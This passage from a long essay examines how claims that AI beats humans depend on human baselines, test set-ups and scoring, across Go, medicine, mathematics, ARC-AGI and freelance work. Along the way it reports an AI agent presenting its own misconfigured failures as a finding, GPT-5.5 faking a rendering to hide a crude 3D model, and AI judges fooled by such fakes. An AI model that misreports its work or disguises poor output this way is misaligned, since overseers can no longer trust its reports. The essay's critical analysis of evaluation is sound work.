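One objection in the comments was that a computer had really beaten KataGo, since people only carried out a strategy that another program had found using a lot of computation. The post's author compared this to a chess player who uses a computer to find a refutation of an opponent's favourite opening. Nobody would say that the computer had won that game. The comparison is persuasive in Pelrine's case because he had to recognize when the idea applied, adapt it to new positions and play the rest of the game himself, and all his moves were legal.

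A commenter replied that preparation could go too far. If someone queried a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and trained a program to beat it, it would be doubtful whether a person using the result had beaten Carlsen. This is a reasonable concern about credit, but it has little bearing on how KataGo would do against an informed opponent, who can use the method regardless of how it was found.

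The disagreement is mostly about which opponents a claim covers. KataGo's superiority over humans in ordinary play is not in serious doubt. Even Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading professional, took a two-stone head start in a 2026 match against it. But the claim that no human can beat KataGo was false once Pelrine had learned the attack. KataGo's networks from 2022 to 2024 were far better than any human in ordinary play, but a strong amateur who knew their weakness could beat them regularly.

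"Superhuman against everyone who is not using this attack" is too generous because it excludes only one known attack, and there may be others that nobody has found yet. Researchers found the gift attack after they had been studying the ring attack for more than a year, and new forms of the ring attack kept appearing. A deliberate search can find flaws that years of normal use miss, even when the users are experts. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly, yet Wang's team knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

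The forum post goes further and argues that a human champion would have no comparable weakness, because only another top player could exploit any flaws an attacker found in Carlsen's play. This is plausible, since people usually grasp the danger of a ring after a few examples, while KataGo needed far more. But nobody can test it, because an attacker can play millions of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, while a human champion would get tired, notice the pattern and change strategy before the attacker had learned anything.

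## The human side of the comparison

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played professionals with reputations to protect. Researchers who test language models rarely have such opponents, so they compare the model with a human baseline, the measured performance of a group of people on the same task. If those people have the wrong expertise, too little time, poor pay or none of their usual tools, the AI looks better than it is. Reporting an average can have the same effect because it hides the best people in the group.

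The time limit alone can reverse a result. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. A developer who ran only the two-hour test could have announced that AI beat experts at research. Today's agents are far better than the ones tested then.

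*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports those figures and gives two human scores for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Experts in the relevant fields scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized themselves. A model that scored 70% would outperform the experts on the first figure but not on the second.

### Missing details

By 2023, language models had outscored people on several tests of reading and language understanding, and some researchers suggested that these tasks were solved. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) replied that serious flaws in the benchmarks affected the comparison with humans.

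Two years later, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) published a broader review, *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They drew recommendations from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, turned them into a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and used it to examine 115 baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI reliably.

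A narrower audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), covers 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 of them included a human baseline. Of those, 47 gave a score, but only one gave a time limit and only one gave the resolution of the screen people used. Some of the other 48 may have had no time limit, but a reader cannot tell.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks for most of what a reader would need to judge a human baseline. Developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's, and justify any use of a different statistic for the humans. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one was inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another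 point of reference.

A baseline can be weak even if it is well reported. Microsoft's best-known study of medical diagnosis disclosed most of the items on that list, yet the company based a much broader claim on it.

### Doctors without search or colleagues

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of them into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the questions and makes up plausible results for any test that the original article does not mention. Another model grades the diagnosis.

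The 21 doctors in the study were right 19.9% of the time. Microsoft's system, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors, reached 80% while spending less on tests than the doctors, and its most accurate version reached 85.5%. The company's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), described this as more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. It added that AI's clinical reasoning abilities could in many respects "exceed those of any individual physician".

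The comparison group was a poor basis for a claim about any physician. Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, but King and Nori say these cases often require several specialists. A family doctor would normally refer many of these patients. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with a whole hospital team instead.

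The doctors also worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or language models. Banning web searches was reasonable because the original articles are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But that reason does not apply to textbooks or to colleagues who had not read the case.

The doctors had no time limit, but they were asked to complete as many cases as possible, which gave them a reason to move on. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, very little time for cases chosen because they had been hard to solve. They never learned whether their answers were right.

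The doctors' scores also varied widely. The AI was about four times as accurate as the average doctor, but only about twice as accurate as the best one, who got 41%. Some of that doctor's lead over the others may have been luck, since each doctor completed only about 36 cases.

Two other differences matter less than they seem to. The AI system simulated a panel while each doctor worked alone, but OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% with a simple prompt and no panel. The AI's main scores cover all 304 cases and the doctors saw only the 56 newest, but the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set.

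### Doctors with their usual tools

An earlier study of similar cases gives some idea of how much search helps doctors. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), 20 clinicians read full case reports and listed up to ten possible diagnoses. Their lists included the correct one 33.6% of the time without help and 44.4% of the time when they could use search engines and standard medical resources. The study's language model alone included it 59.1% of the time. Letting the doctors look things up reduced the model's lead from about 25 percentage points to about 15.

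Brodeur and colleagues also compared o1-preview, an early version of o1, with doctors who could use the internet and medical reference works. The model did better than the doctors on written cases about both treatment and diagnosis, although its lead on diagnosis fell just short of statistical significance.

| Study and task | Doctors' tools | Doctors | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues, one final diagnosis | None | 19.9% | 80–85.5% |
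| *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis*, list of ten | None | 33.6% | 59.1% |
| *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis*, list of ten | Search and standard resources | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, managing a patient's care | Search and standard resources | 34% | 86% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, diagnosis | Search and standard resources | 74% | 97% |

Each study used its own scoring, so the rows are not comparable. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, the doctors' scores came from earlier studies, so different graders may explain a little of the gap. But the 52-point lead on the management cases is far too large for missing tools to explain.

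A larger and more recent experiment supports this. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American generalists cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for six patients: two with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The doctors did better when they could use AI, but even then they scored below many AI systems working alone.

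The scoring may have favoured the AI systems somewhat. An automated grader compared each plan with a long list of possible actions and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned patient advice and follow-up visits. Wu and colleagues think doctors may not have seen it as their job to cover all of this, although the instructions asked them to. Doctors who write short notes to colleagues would lose points even if their patients got good care.

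None of these comparisons involved specialists in the relevant disease. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) came closer by comparing an AI system called Dr. CaBot with the experts who had originally discussed the *New England Journal* cases in front of colleagues. Both worked from the same case presentation, and the study excluded cases in which the expert had known the answer or treated the patient.

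Five internal medicine doctors, who did not know who had written each text, rated CaBot's discussions higher than the experts' for overall quality, justification, citations and how well they would engage a learner. They failed to identify the author in 46 of 62 judgements. But these ratings measure how good a written argument looks to doctors who were mostly still in training, not how accurate it is. On accuracy, Buckley and colleagues claim only that CaBot reached the experts' level.

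The evidence from medicine therefore supports the claim that language models outperform generalists on difficult written cases, even when the generalists have their usual tools. It does not support using the fourfold advantage to measure how much better AI is than doctors, because the lead in accuracy largely disappears when the models are compared with experts on the same kind of case.

### FrontierMath: one contest and three human scores

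Mathematics offers a cleaner example of how the choice of statistic can determine the result of the comparison. FrontierMath is a set of 300 problems that range from advanced undergraduate exercises to questions that would challenge Fields Medalists. The research group Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, held a contest at MIT in 2025 to find out how well people do.

About 40 people took part, in eight teams of four or five. All had shown exceptional ability, for example through a PhD or strong competition results. They had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could write code and use the internet, but not generative AI. Epoch then gave the same problems to OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models on the benchmark at the time. It solved five, or 22%.

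| Human score | Problems solved out of 23 | Percentage | Compared with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% | Lower |
| Best team | 6 | 26% | Higher |
| All teams combined | 8 | 35% | Higher |

The combined score counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. Humans were well ahead on that measure, and o4-mini solved none of the problems that all eight teams failed to solve. But the model beat the average team, so "AI outperforms teams of gifted mathematicians" and "AI has not caught up with mathematicians" would both have been defensible headlines.

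Epoch thought the average was a little too low and the combined score too high. No team had experts in all four advanced subjects, so the average team lacked knowledge that a well-chosen team would have had. The combined score gave humans eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. A fair comparison with that score would also give the model eight attempts.

A combined score also depends on how many teams take part. If every team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, eight teams would together solve

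1 − (1 − 0.19)⁸ ≈ 81%

of the problems. The actual figure was 35%, because the teams mostly solved the same problems and failed on the rest. Still, adding more teams can only raise a combined score, even if none of them is any better than the first eight.

Several of the contest's conditions probably held the teams back. Teams had less than 12 minutes per problem, although members could work in parallel. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each. The prizes, from $400 to $1,000, depended on points rather than the number of problems solved. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem and one for an easier one, with a bonus for covering more subjects. They were therefore trying to maximize their points rather than the statistic that Epoch reported.

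Other conditions helped the human participants. Epoch wanted to compare reasoning rather than knowledge, and a model's knowledge covers more areas of mathematics than any person's. Epoch therefore picked problems that needed less background or suited the participants' expertise. It said AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark, which did not have this adjustment.

Epoch then tried to estimate a human score for all 300 problems by reweighting the contest results to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty. This gave 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams combined, and Epoch suggested a baseline of 30–50%. The same calculation gave o4-mini 37%, but its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%. Epoch acknowledged this mismatch and doubted the method.

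Because of this mismatch, a reader could easily compare the reweighted human figures with the model's measured 19% and conclude that humans were far ahead. If the reweighting applies to both sides, the model falls between the average team and the combined score, as it did in the contest.

### ARC-AGI-2: a baseline that was too high

A human baseline can also make AI look worse than it is. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that people can attempt without special knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The benchmark's leaderboard lists a "Human Panel" at 100%.

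No person is known to have scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the final test sets. The 100% is therefore a combined score, like the 35% in the FrontierMath contest, but it was guaranteed because the organizers kept only puzzles that people had solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the benchmark's successor, describes the human testing more accurately as a way "to ensure 100% solvability".

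The selection rule let in some puzzles that most people would fail. If each of *n* testers has a chance *p* of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With nine testers, a puzzle that only one person in five can solve has a 56% chance of being included in the benchmark. A benchmark made entirely of such puzzles would have a listed human score of 100%, while a typical person would score 20%.

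A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimated the score of an average participant. According to a chart in the technical paper, about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the set used to rank AI models. The organizers had said that 9 or 10 people attempted each puzzle on average, so the average score was 53% at most. The post also notes that the 98% listed for the earlier ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score. ARC-AGI-2 is considerably harder for humans, but comparing its listed human score with that 98% makes it look slightly easier.

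The 53% is a rough estimate, since it combines a reading from a chart with an approximate number of testers. Chollet and colleagues report higher figures, but for other sets of puzzles. People solved 62% of everything they attempted, including puzzles that the organizers later dropped. On the puzzles the organizers kept, the success rate was 66% or 75%, depending on how it was counted. The post's author suspects that a large set of easier training puzzles raised the 75%.

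The average may also understate what people could do if they tried harder. Participants received $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, so the best way to earn money was to skip anything that looked difficult. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so many skipped puzzles would have counted as failures. Someone with unlimited time for each puzzle might do much better than 53%, though they probably wouldn't reach 100%.

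The choice between these baselines affected how people described AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 52.9%, about the same as the average participant. Yet Margondai and colleagues, who quote the 62% figure, wrote that at the end of that year the best commercial systems were still far below the human baseline, which is true only if the baseline is close to 100%. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, which would be well above an average person's score but is still below the leaderboard's figure.

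The 100% is reasonable evidence that the puzzles are solvable, so a model's failures cannot all be due to impossible questions. But it is little evidence of how a typical person, or even a very good one, would do on the whole test. Some puzzles may have more than one sensible answer, which would make a perfect score partly a matter of luck.

### TasteVal: paying experts to prepare

*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, has a much stronger human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) created eight AI research problems to measure how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. On each problem, a person or model proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back. Everyone gets the same agent, and it is not told whether it is working for a human. Because the agent writes the code, a good researcher who programs slowly is not at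 a disadvantage.

The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and who had done research directly related to their problem. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review. Humans and models then had the same budgets of 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours in total. At least two experts tried each problem, and only the best attempt counted towards the baseline, while the models' scores were averages over six runs.

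The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, still beat the best expert attempts, using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). It would typically need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40. A second Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, was about 1.7 times as efficient, but its range extended below 1, so it may not have been better than the experts.

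This is far more convincing than a win over an average of rushed volunteers, but it is not a win over the best researchers alive. The best of *n* randomly chosen people is on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way up the distribution, so the best of three experts per problem would be at about the 75th percentile of the people Jaffe and Sherburn could have recruited. Reaching the 95th percentile would take 19 experts per problem.

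An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the baseline cost about $220,000 for eight problems, which helps explain why strong baselines are rare. Although the experts and the model had equal computing budgets, total spending was unequal, and the model might have done even better with another $8,800 per attempt.

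The problems may have suited the models, because every experiment received a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half. Four problems are too few to be sure of this drop, and no expert tried the harder version, so it is unclear whether humans would have coped better. They might have, since the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance.

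### Equal restrictions

Even TasteVal did not let its experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though many researchers now do so at work. Defenders of such rules can argue that restrictions on the humans are fair as long as the AI faces the same ones. In the Microsoft study, the models could not search the internet either, and could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. King and Nori wrote that the doctors were restricted "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance".

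This is a good defence of a claim about unaided skill. If researchers want to know whether a model or a doctor reasons better from memory, they should take the reference books away from both. Epoch made a similar choice when it picked problems that depended less on background knowledge.

But equal restrictions do not reveal who would do the job better, because the two sides may lose different amounts. Suppose that their normal tools would add *g*(AI) points to the AI's score and *g*(human) points to the human's. Then

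lead with tools = lead without tools + *g*(AI) − *g*(human).

The model's lead stays the same only if both sides gain equally. In the 2023 diagnosis study, doctors with search scored almost 11 points higher than doctors without it, so the model would have needed a similar gain to keep its full lead.

It is hard to guess whether a language model would benefit from looking things up as a doctor does. It has already absorbed a great deal of medical literature in training, so it might gain less. But Buckley and colleagues found that o3 could identify the source of a medical claim from memory only 27% of the time, while CaBot, which is built on o3, did so 54% of the time with a database to search. Finding a citation is a different task from making a diagnosis, but the result is a reason to test models with tools too.

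Some restrictions apply to both sides but affect them unequally. A rule against consulting colleagues takes away a normal part of a doctor's work but doesn't hinder a single model. A rule that both sides must type at human speed would barely affect people but would slow a chatbot enormously, as it did in the persuasion experiment.

Doctors' normal tools now often include AI. According to a figure cited by Wu and colleagues, 66% of American physicians use language models. A hospital deciding whether and how to use such a model therefore has at least three options to compare: doctors with conventional tools, the model alone, and doctors with the model. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that tests of AI alone measure something different from tests of people working with it, and that researchers too often treat AI's performance alone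 as the only thing worth testing.

Some medical trials already measure what an AI model adds beyond an ordinary internet search. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), doctors first diagnosed five cases from their own knowledge, then went through the same cases again with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. A contest between an AI and an unaided doctor cannot separate these effects.

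Wu and colleagues' trial gives the most useful answer so far. The doctors with GPT-5.4 did worse than many AI systems alone, largely because they left out many of the model's good suggestions. On average, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model per case. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' answers and the model's, because the doctors had also thought of appropriate steps that the model had missed.

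## Chosen tasks, test set-ups and scoring of language models

Most claims about language models rest on benchmarks, where no opponent is trying to beat the model and any human scores come from people who took the test separately. Benchmarks have no game settings such as couriers or hero pools, but someone still has to choose the tasks, the software that connects the model to them, and the scoring method. Any of these choices can change a result by tens of percentage points.

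### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and the score rewards both finishing and using few actions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, a score listed in *Results* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The same model scored 70.3% with the foundation's standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

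A test set-up is the software, prompts, tools and computing budget used with a model during an evaluation. The two set-ups described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* differ in how they handle memory. A game can run to hundreds of moves, and a language model loses its earlier reasoning unless the software sends it back. The standard set-up lets the model write notes to itself and carries them through the game. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

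ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has a fuller breakdown for the previous version of the model, at six levels of reasoning effort (roughly, how much working-out the model does before it acts):

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
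| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory affected scores far more than reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter, the model scored almost perfectly even without extended reasoning, and every run cost less than the cheapest run on the standard set-up. The two figures people usually compare, 99.9% and 62.7%, are the best scores for each set-up and come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points to about 80.

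Both columns are sound, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models through the same minimal interface, which leaves each model to select what to write down. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its own developer's memory features. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get when they buy the model from OpenAI. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their train of thought after every move.

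The choice of set-up can reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, almost nine points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's list of results, Fable scored 97.72%, about two points less than Astra. The list does not label the set-ups, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so it presumably gives each model's better score. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore the best model at ARC-AGI-3 if each developer may supply the memory, but not if everyone has to use the same notes.

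Neither set-up supports the broadest claim made about these scores, that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has begun. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without naming the set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had declared the era of AGI based on that number, although ARC Prize published both figures the same day. The headline is a little unfair, since the standard set-up is also a harness (the software around a model). ARC Prize had raised a better objection when it launched the benchmark, saying that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, so even 100% on the standard set-up would not have justified the claim.

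ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third set-up, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model built separate programs for finding its way, fighting and tracking moving patrols. The people who set the benchmark's human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

### A model without its memory

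The standard set-up for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. In July 2026, the model scored 7.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI ran the model again with its reasoning retained and old context summarized, and reported a higher score than Opus 5's.

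ARC Prize replied that a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair. This argument for equal restrictions has the same weakness here as it did for doctors and diagnostic models. If OpenAI trained its model to build on its earlier reasoning, deleting that reasoning handicaps it more than it handicaps a model that has learned to keep good notes.

Nobody should have read the 7.8% as the limit of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. If *s* is one of the possible set-ups, then

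score with the best set-up ≥ score with *s*.

An honest score is a lower bound on a model's ability, provided the set-up does not do the task for the model or leak the answers. Similarly, a successful attack on KataGo gives a lower bound on how exploitable it is. A low score may mean only that nobody has yet found a good set-up, but that possibility does not justify claiming a higher ability before a test has shown it.

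### Code that passes its tests

Software benchmarks usually count a task as solved if the model's code passes a set of automatic tests. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined what such tests miss. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests on 38% of the tasks. METR then reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would and found none of it ready to use. Even when the main function worked, the agent had left out tests or documentation, or had written code that was badly formatted or hard to maintain.

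The passing code was still useful. METR estimated that repairing it would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. Eighteen tasks are a small sample, and current agents write far better code. But the study shows how a benchmark with no errors in its tests can give a success rate of 38% when none of the work is finished.

The tests can also be faulty. Margondai and colleagues cite estimates that leaked solutions and weak tests inflated success rates on SWE-bench, a popular set of software problems, severalfold. Models could name the file containing a bug from the description alone. They did so far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others, which suggests they had memorized parts of those projects.

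### Epoch AI grades its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried a stricter method by testing models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other.

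The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) nevertheless write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report might well have passed the work.

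Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data center about as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

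It is easy to misread a score of 65% as meaning that the model can do 65% of the work. Suppose that a task has *k* requirements, a model meets each with probability *r*, and the results are independent. The chance that the whole task is acceptable is

*r*ᵏ.

If acceptable work must meet ten independent requirements, a model that meets 65% of them on average would produce acceptable work about 1% of the time, and one that meets 82% would do so about 14% of the time. A model would have to meet 93% to succeed on half of its tasks. Real requirements are not independent, since a model that misunderstands the brief will fail several at once, so the gap between requirements met and tasks completed is smaller in practice. Still, this is why a model can meet many more requirements while producing barely more usable work, and why the share of usable work may then rise quickly.

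Two features of the trial worked against the models. They got one attempt without feedback, whereas Epoch's employees get comments on their first drafts. Hong and colleagues also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A trial that excludes tasks AI can do will tend to find that AI fails at all the rest. The results support the claim that these models could not replace Epoch's staff, but they understate how much of the staff's work AI can already take over.

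### Judging the judges

Grading by hand is slow and expensive, so developers are tempted to have another AI model do it. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, is a good test of this idea. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and the agent succeeds if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the nonprofit that developed the index together with the company Scale AI, describes an attempt to automate this judgement. The team built an AI judge that opened both versions in the relevant software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. They adjusted its strictness until its overall success rate for four earlier systems matched the human judges' 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models:

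| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models nearly correctly but made them look two to three times as capable as they were. It also hid most of the difference between them. Opus 4.8 succeeded a third more often than GPT-5.5 by the human count, but only 5% more often by the AI judge's count.

The likely reason is that checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it used an image generator to make a good-looking picture instead. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shape to catch this, and current agents can't reliably operate 3D software. Better AI models produce more convincing fakes, so a judge that was accurate for last year's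 models may be badly wrong about this year's.

People are also imperfect judges, and it matters what they are asked to judge. Researchers have often rated AI reviews of scientific papers by whether the AI recommends the same verdict as human reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out that this is a weak test, because when a leading AI conference had two committees assess the same submissions, one rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Kim, Yoon and colleagues instead had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers for whether each was correct, important and backed by evidence.

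GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of these ratings, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The composite is a far better basis for claiming superiority over experts than agreement with a verdict, but a reviewer who lists only the strongest points will have a higher average than one who also mentions small errors. The team had told the AI reviewers to make no more than five criticisms, and they averaged 4.2 per review, while human reviews averaged 8.8. If the composite is read as the share of criticisms that were good, the AI made about 2.5 good ones per paper and a human about 4.2. This comparison is rough because the 8.8 covers all the human reviewers, not just the best-rated ones.

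Kim and colleagues did not claim that AI could replace human reviewers. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans and had 16 recurring weaknesses that people did not share, such as losing track of material spread over several files. Pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. Replacing three human reviewers with three AI reviewers would therefore lose more than a one-to-one comparison suggests.

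### Tidy tasks and paid projects

Two tests released in late 2025 measured whether AI could match professionals' work, with very different results. OpenAI's GDPval consisted of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and graded the work without knowing who or what had produced it. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best model's work was at least as good as the experts' in just under half of the tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, released in October, the best agent scored 2.5%.

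Both figures rest on human judgement, so automatic scoring cannot explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from the tasks. In a self-contained GDPval task, the model gets precise instructions and some reference files and produces something like a report or a spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index took whole projects from freelance platforms, including animated advertisements, architectural plans, 3D product designs and audio work. These need many files, specialized software and aesthetic judgement. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below professional quality, and that 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with videos cut short or folders left empty.

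The best agent's 2.5% means that it succeeded on six of the index's 240 projects, earning $1,720. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety had measured 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 2.5% result strongly supported the argument that AI was good only at tidy exam questions, but for less than a year.

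The set-up had also changed, so part of the rise may not be due to the models. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful chip where the work needed one. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client might, and the first revised it. The stated aim was to avoid understating what the models could do. Testing the older systems in the new set-up would have separated the two effects, but the center reports no such results. The models clearly account for a good deal of the rise, since GPT-5.5 reached only 6.3% with the same kind of help. That comparison is slightly uneven, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project to allow for its higher prices, while the others had $50.

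At 41.3%, Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most projects. The average also doesn't show how widely AI performance varies between projects. Software tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but the center found no such pattern in the freelance projects. Current models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail at jobs that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music. A claim that AI matches freelancers should therefore name the kind of project. The index also leaves out work that requires going back and forth with a client, which is a large part of many freelancers' jobs.

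The choice of difficulty setting can also restrict a test. Slay the Spire is a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower. In tests that Mantell and Stewart describe, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. A developer who reported only the first figure could make the model sound unbeatable. The testers worried that models had absorbed years of advice about the game, so they tried its sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, compared with about 95% for top players. Prior knowledge therefore cannot fully explain Astra's results or the gap between it and the best humans.

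When a benchmark combines many tasks into one score, which model leads depends on the mix of tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke down Epoch's index at the model's launch. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Adding tasks does not necessarily make rankings less fragile. In Oh's analysis of a language benchmark with 57 subjects, rankings were about as fragile with all 57 as with seven, and most fragile among the top ten models, where developers most often claim to be best.

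### Persuasion in one sitting and over eight weeks

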